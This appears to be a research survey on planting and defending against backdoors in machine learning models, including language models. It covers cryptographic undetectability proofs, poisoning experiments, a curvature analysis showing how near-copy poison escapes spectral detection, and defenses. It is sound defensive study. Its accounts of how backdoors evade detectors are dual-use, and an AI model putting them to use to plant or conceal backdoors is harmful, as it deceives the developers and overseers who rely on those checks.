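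"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, to get the decision the company wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this classifier from one trained honestly. Every practical detector would then have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5, however many models it was trained on.

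They prove that such backdoors exist in three settings.

| Kind of model | What the attacker controls | What the detector sees | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The finished model | Only the answers to its own queries | Forging digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features | The random numbers used in training | The weights, the training data and the random numbers | Continuous Learning With Errors, which is tied to problems about lattices |
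| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | The same | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data |

The first and broadest result is that, without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't produce a new one, and the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. The guarantee applies only when the customer can query the model but can't read its weights.

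The other two results apply to someone who downloads a model, but only if the model is of a simple kind. In both, the first layer is random and fixed, and training sets only the final layer. The attacker runs the proper training algorithm on the proper data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a client could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them, although producing the proof would take much more computation than the training.

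*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended this type of guarantee to standard pre-trained image classifiers. The guarantee applies when an attacker edits the weights and a detector has to tell the edited model from a copy of the original with random noise added.

All of these theorems assume that the problems in the last column are hard, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The theorems show that certain backdoors are undetectable, but they don't imply that the backdoors attackers normally plant are undetectable.

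### Why data poisoning is a separate case

The attackers in these theorems choose the weights or the random numbers, which an attacker who only publishes poisoned text on the web can't do. The developer's training run determines the weights, so this attacker has no direct way to ensure that finding the backdoor would require solving a hard problem. Goldwasser and colleagues agree, and they think poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard because spectral methods have caught it before. They base this expectation on experience, but spectral methods have also missed some poisoned datasets.

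Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, addresses part of this question with a proof about whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that only the attacker can work out, just as only the holder of a key can sign a message. Suppose that information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data, and that the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs. Then the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Training therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

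Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule on new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models predicted it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, reaching 82–87% accuracy on them, but on new lists both sides did no better than guessing. Neither rule gave the attacker a working backdoor that the defender could not predict.

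The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which someone who downloads a model lacks. A further experiment used trigger inversion to search for such examples. The backdoor required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. For one or two strings, examples found by inversion were as useful as examples labelled by the attacker. For three to eight, the defender needed a larger sample, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The experiment also gave the search the attacker's target response.

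Kaneko states that the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The proof also excludes attacks that carry information in the poisoned inputs instead of their labels. These results therefore leave two questions about weights open: whether an attacker who only supplies data can produce a backdoor that every efficient detector misses, and whether an efficient detector exists for every backdoor such an attacker can plant.

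### A curvature spike that can vanish

For one family of tests, there is a mathematical account of how poison can escape. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example, and that also describes very wide neural networks. The analysis concerns curvature in the space of inputs, or how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. (Keenan and colleagues measured curvature in the space of weights.)

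The attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples with the target label. Their effect on a triggered input is proportional to

m / (c + κm)

where c is the strength of the penalty on complicated solutions and κ is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. The effect at first grows in proportion to m and then levels off, much as b does in the two-weight model. The poison also creates a spike, a single direction in which the loss bends unusually sharply. For a common kernel based on distance, its size is

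spike = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (effect)²

Here r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the kernel treats two inputs as similar.

Because the spike scales with the square of the backdoor's effect, weakening a backdoor reduces the spike faster than the effect. Cutting the effect to a tenth cuts the spike to a hundredth. The factor r² matters more. With ℓ = 1 and an effect of 1, the spike is 0.25 at a distance of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01. If the triggered input is almost a copy of the poisoned examples, the attack therefore works at full strength while the spike nearly disappears. In a linear model, the corresponding factor doesn't shrink like this, so an effective backdoor leaves a visible spike.

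Granziol argues that two triggered pictures of different ships, which can have very different pixels, become near-copies inside a trained network because its last layers draw all examples with the same label together. Plots of a poisoned CIFAR-10 network's features support this: triggered images from every class ended up in a compact region near the target class. It is not established how close the features must be for the formula to hold.

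In experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack worked at some poison rates too low for the sharpest direction to resemble the trigger, so examining that direction did not reveal the backdoor. Penalising the network's sensitivity to its inputs weakened the attack but always reduced accuracy on clean test images.

Granziol calls the poison in the near-copy regime provably undetectable by spectral means. This claim is much narrower than the cryptographic ones because it rules out only a test based on this spike, and a different efficient test might still succeed. The formula also covers only one of the two terms that make up the curvature. The other term, which is proportional to the gap between the model's output and the label, can remain when the spike vanishes.

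### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game that makes this precise:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
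3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw keeps the attacker from knowing the trigger when choosing f. An attacker who knew it could choose an f that already behaved oddly on the trigger and present the normal function as the backdoored one, which would make the two cases indistinguishable.

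A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/VC, but not otherwise. Here VC is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's bound. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender's chance of failure is on the order of one in ten thousand if the backdoor affects one input in ten million. If it affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

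Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because of how the defender tests an input. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on a sample of fresh inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether this function agrees with the model on the input in question. If the backdoor is rare, most samples contain no input that it affects, so the new function usually doesn't learn the backdoor and disagrees with the model on the trigger. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching relies on a similar idea.

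Learning a function can take an impractical amount of time, so Christiano and colleagues also study what an efficient defender can do. They prove that any efficiently learnable class of functions is efficiently defendable. Defence is sometimes much easier than learning, as with decision trees, which compute their output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely. If f sends the trigger down a path of d₁ questions and f* sends it down a path of d₂, the two trees disagree on every input that has the same answers as the trigger to all of those questions, which is at least a fraction 2^−(d₁+d₂) of inputs.

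A backdoor that affects no more than 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs therefore needs paths whose lengths add up to at least 40, so one of them has at least 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can run the tree once on each input and flag any that reaches such a leaf.

The negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size, which include almost every computation a program can do quickly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble these circuits so that no efficient defender wins the game. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks. But the attacker in this game writes the function directly. Researchers don't yet know whether shallow circuits are defendable, and the answer might be more relevant to practical networks, which have a limited number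 of layers.

The game also draws the trigger from the ordinary distribution of inputs, so the theorem does not cover triggers that are rare strings of characters, but a filter for unusual text might catch those.

### Removing what nobody has found

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without first checking for one, even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable.

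Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, such as 2x + 1, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 4. The defender queries the model at two other points, say 1 and 2, receives 3 and 5, and extends the line through them to get 9, the correct answer at x = 4. When each example has many inputs, the method picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such points without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer.

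This requires no access to the weights and no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs n. Training a linear model from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. However, the answer is less precise than the model, because extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer accurate to within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 1,000, the model must be 20,000 times more precise than the answer the defender gets. An improved version loses less precision if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

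Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a related result for polynomials, with errors that grow much faster as the degree rises. For a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they let the attacker choose which input to target.

They assume that the true answers are close to a function of the right type and that the defender knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, but they assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. These assumptions are reasonable for some numerical predictions. Nobody knows a suitable type of function for recognising road signs or writing program code, so the repairs that researchers have tried on such models have been tested but not proven to work.
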